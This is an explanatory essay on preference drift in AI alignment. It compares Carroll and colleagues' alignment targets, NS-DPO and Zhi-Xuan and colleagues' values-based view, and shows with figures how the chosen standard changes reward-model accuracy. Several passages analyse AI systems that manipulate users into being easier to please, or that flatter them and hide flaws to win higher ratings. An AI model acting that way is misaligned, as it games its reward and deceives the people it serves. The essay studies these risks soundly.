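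Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible targets:

| Target | Whose judgment counts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections to being changed count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Old preferences can become locked in |
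| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have developed without the system | The system cannot help people improve on that path, and may still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
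| Privileged reward | One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach, each of which must find the system at least as good as inaction | Inaction may be the only option left |

All eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare either encourage the system to influence people in ways they may not want or make it too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct target exists. They are still fairly optimistic, because people often help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

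Son and colleagues describe NS-DPO as closest to privileged reward and initial reward. It resembles privileged reward because it treats present preferences as mattering most, and initial reward because the model stays fixed after training. Future users will therefore talk to a model that learned preferences from their past. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes the same point about preference training in general, calling what the model learns a "static snapshot".

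NS-DPO therefore has the problems of both targets. The developer must decide that the latest preferences are the right ones, which the method cannot establish, and those preferences start to become outdated as soon as the model is released. Retraining on new labels helps if people have changed independently of the model. Carroll and colleagues warn that if the model changed people, they may simply restate the preferences it gave them.

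The same problem can inflate reward accuracy. If an assistant flatters its users until they come to expect it, next year's labels will mark flattering responses as better, and a reward model that rates those responses highly will score well. Carroll and colleagues see a similar pressure in ordinary RLHF, where annotators judge finished responses and training therefore rewards whatever persuades them, including flattery and hiding flaws.

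### The case for following recent preferences

Recent preferences are still a reasonable default. The answer affects the person asking today, and a new vegetarian should not have to keep rejecting suggestions of chicken. Old labels may also reflect facts or options that have since changed. Overriding recent preferences would also give developers a good deal of power over users, since someone at the company would have to decide that a person's new wish does not count.

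Carroll and colleagues give an example that tests this default. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Following her latest wish respects what she wants now, but it defeats the purpose of her first request, which she made for this situation.

Someone who favors following the most recent preference could answer that Alice is free to reconsider her own rules. That argument is convincing if she chose fast food because she had reconsidered them, but much less so if she was just hungry. An assistant that talks to her can ask which it was. A preference pair usually records only her choice, so a reward model trained on it treats both cases alike.

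The age of a label is also a poor guide to how much thought went into it. If Alice spent weeks on her first decision and seconds on her second, NS-DPO would still give the second more weight because it is newer.

### Preferences and values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences, old or current, should be the target at all. In their view, people often construct preferences to fit a situation, drawing on their values and reasons. A commuter who values both speed and thoroughness may ask about sleep and want one sentence at eight in the morning but a full plan at eight in the evening. Her labels conflict even though her values haven't changed. If the training data leave out the situation, the conflict looks like preference drift or noise.

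They also argue that labels usually record a narrower judgment than what a person wants overall. For example, an annotator might judge whether a response is good of its kind by how well it follows instructions. A reward model trained on such judgments can be useful for similar tasks, but it does not represent what matters to the annotator in their life as a whole.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general assistant should instead follow the standards of its role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Someone who asks how to rob a store would prefer a detailed plan to a refusal. A good assistant should still refuse, even if most of the recent labels favoured the plan.

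Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that the problem can be partly solved by following informed preferences, which discount choices based on ignorance or haste. This works for the man with the sleep supplement. It doesn't settle which preferences to follow when someone changes without learning anything that makes the later view more correct, as when a person slowly loses interest in a career and comes to care more about family. If the preferences of the earlier and later selves are combined, somebody still has to decide how much each self counts.

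Another reply is that, in practice, developers can collect thousands of preference labels and check a model against them, while people disagree about what makes a good assistant and find it hard to state precisely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues largely agree for narrow tasks. When people buy groceries, plan a trip or do mathematics homework, they can usually weigh cost against quality or speed against comfort, so a learned reward may serve them well. They object to using the same approach for an assistant that advises someone on many parts of life over several years.

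Standards also change. In five years, people may expect different things from an assistant that discusses mental health, and developers would probably still learn those expectations from human judgments. A test set of those judgments would also go out of date. Developers who replace preferences with standards therefore still have to decide which labels to trust, although people can then debate the standards and not just which response they like.

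Which preferences a model should follow matters little for a choice between two recipes, where the latest label is about as good a standard as any. It matters much more for requests about health, crime or major life decisions, where a popular response can still be bad for the person or for others.

### How the choice of standard changes the score

Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, and people's latest choices match their old ones on 70 of them. On 20 pairs, people changed their minds after learning something. On the other 10, they were tired or following a fad that they would soon drop. Their considered preferences are then the new labels on the 20 pairs and the old labels on the 10:

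| Model | Accuracy on the latest labels | Accuracy on considered preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every latest label | 100% | 90% |
| Follows considered preferences | 90% | 100% |
| Keeps every old preference | 70% | 80% |

The model that follows people's considered preferences loses 10 points on the latest labels because it doesn't follow fads or the choices people made while tired. A developer who looked only at accuracy on those labels would choose the model that does.

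The ranking can be even more misleading if most changes are passing ones. With 10 informed changes and 20 passing ones, the model that follows every latest label still scores 100% on those labels, and the model that keeps every old preference still scores 70%. Against considered preferences, however, the first model scores 80% and the second 90%, so the ranking reverses.

To get closer to considered preferences, developers can ask the same people again a few weeks later, when they are rested and have the relevant facts, and score the model only on pairs where both answers agree. If someone prefers one response 70% of the time, two independent answers agree 58% of the time, and about 84% of those agreements are on their usual choice. The best achievable accuracy on such pairs therefore rises from 70% to about 84%, but developers need twice as many labels and end up with a smaller test set.

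Developers could report this score next to the one on all the latest labels. Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend a similar pair of measures for chatbot ratings, one that holds the standard fixed and one that reflects what users expect now. A large gap between the two accuracy scores would suggest that many of the latest labels are unstable.

Asking people again later filters out the effects of tiredness and indecision, but not those of lasting influence. A user who has learned to like flattery from an assistant will probably choose the flattering response again a month later.
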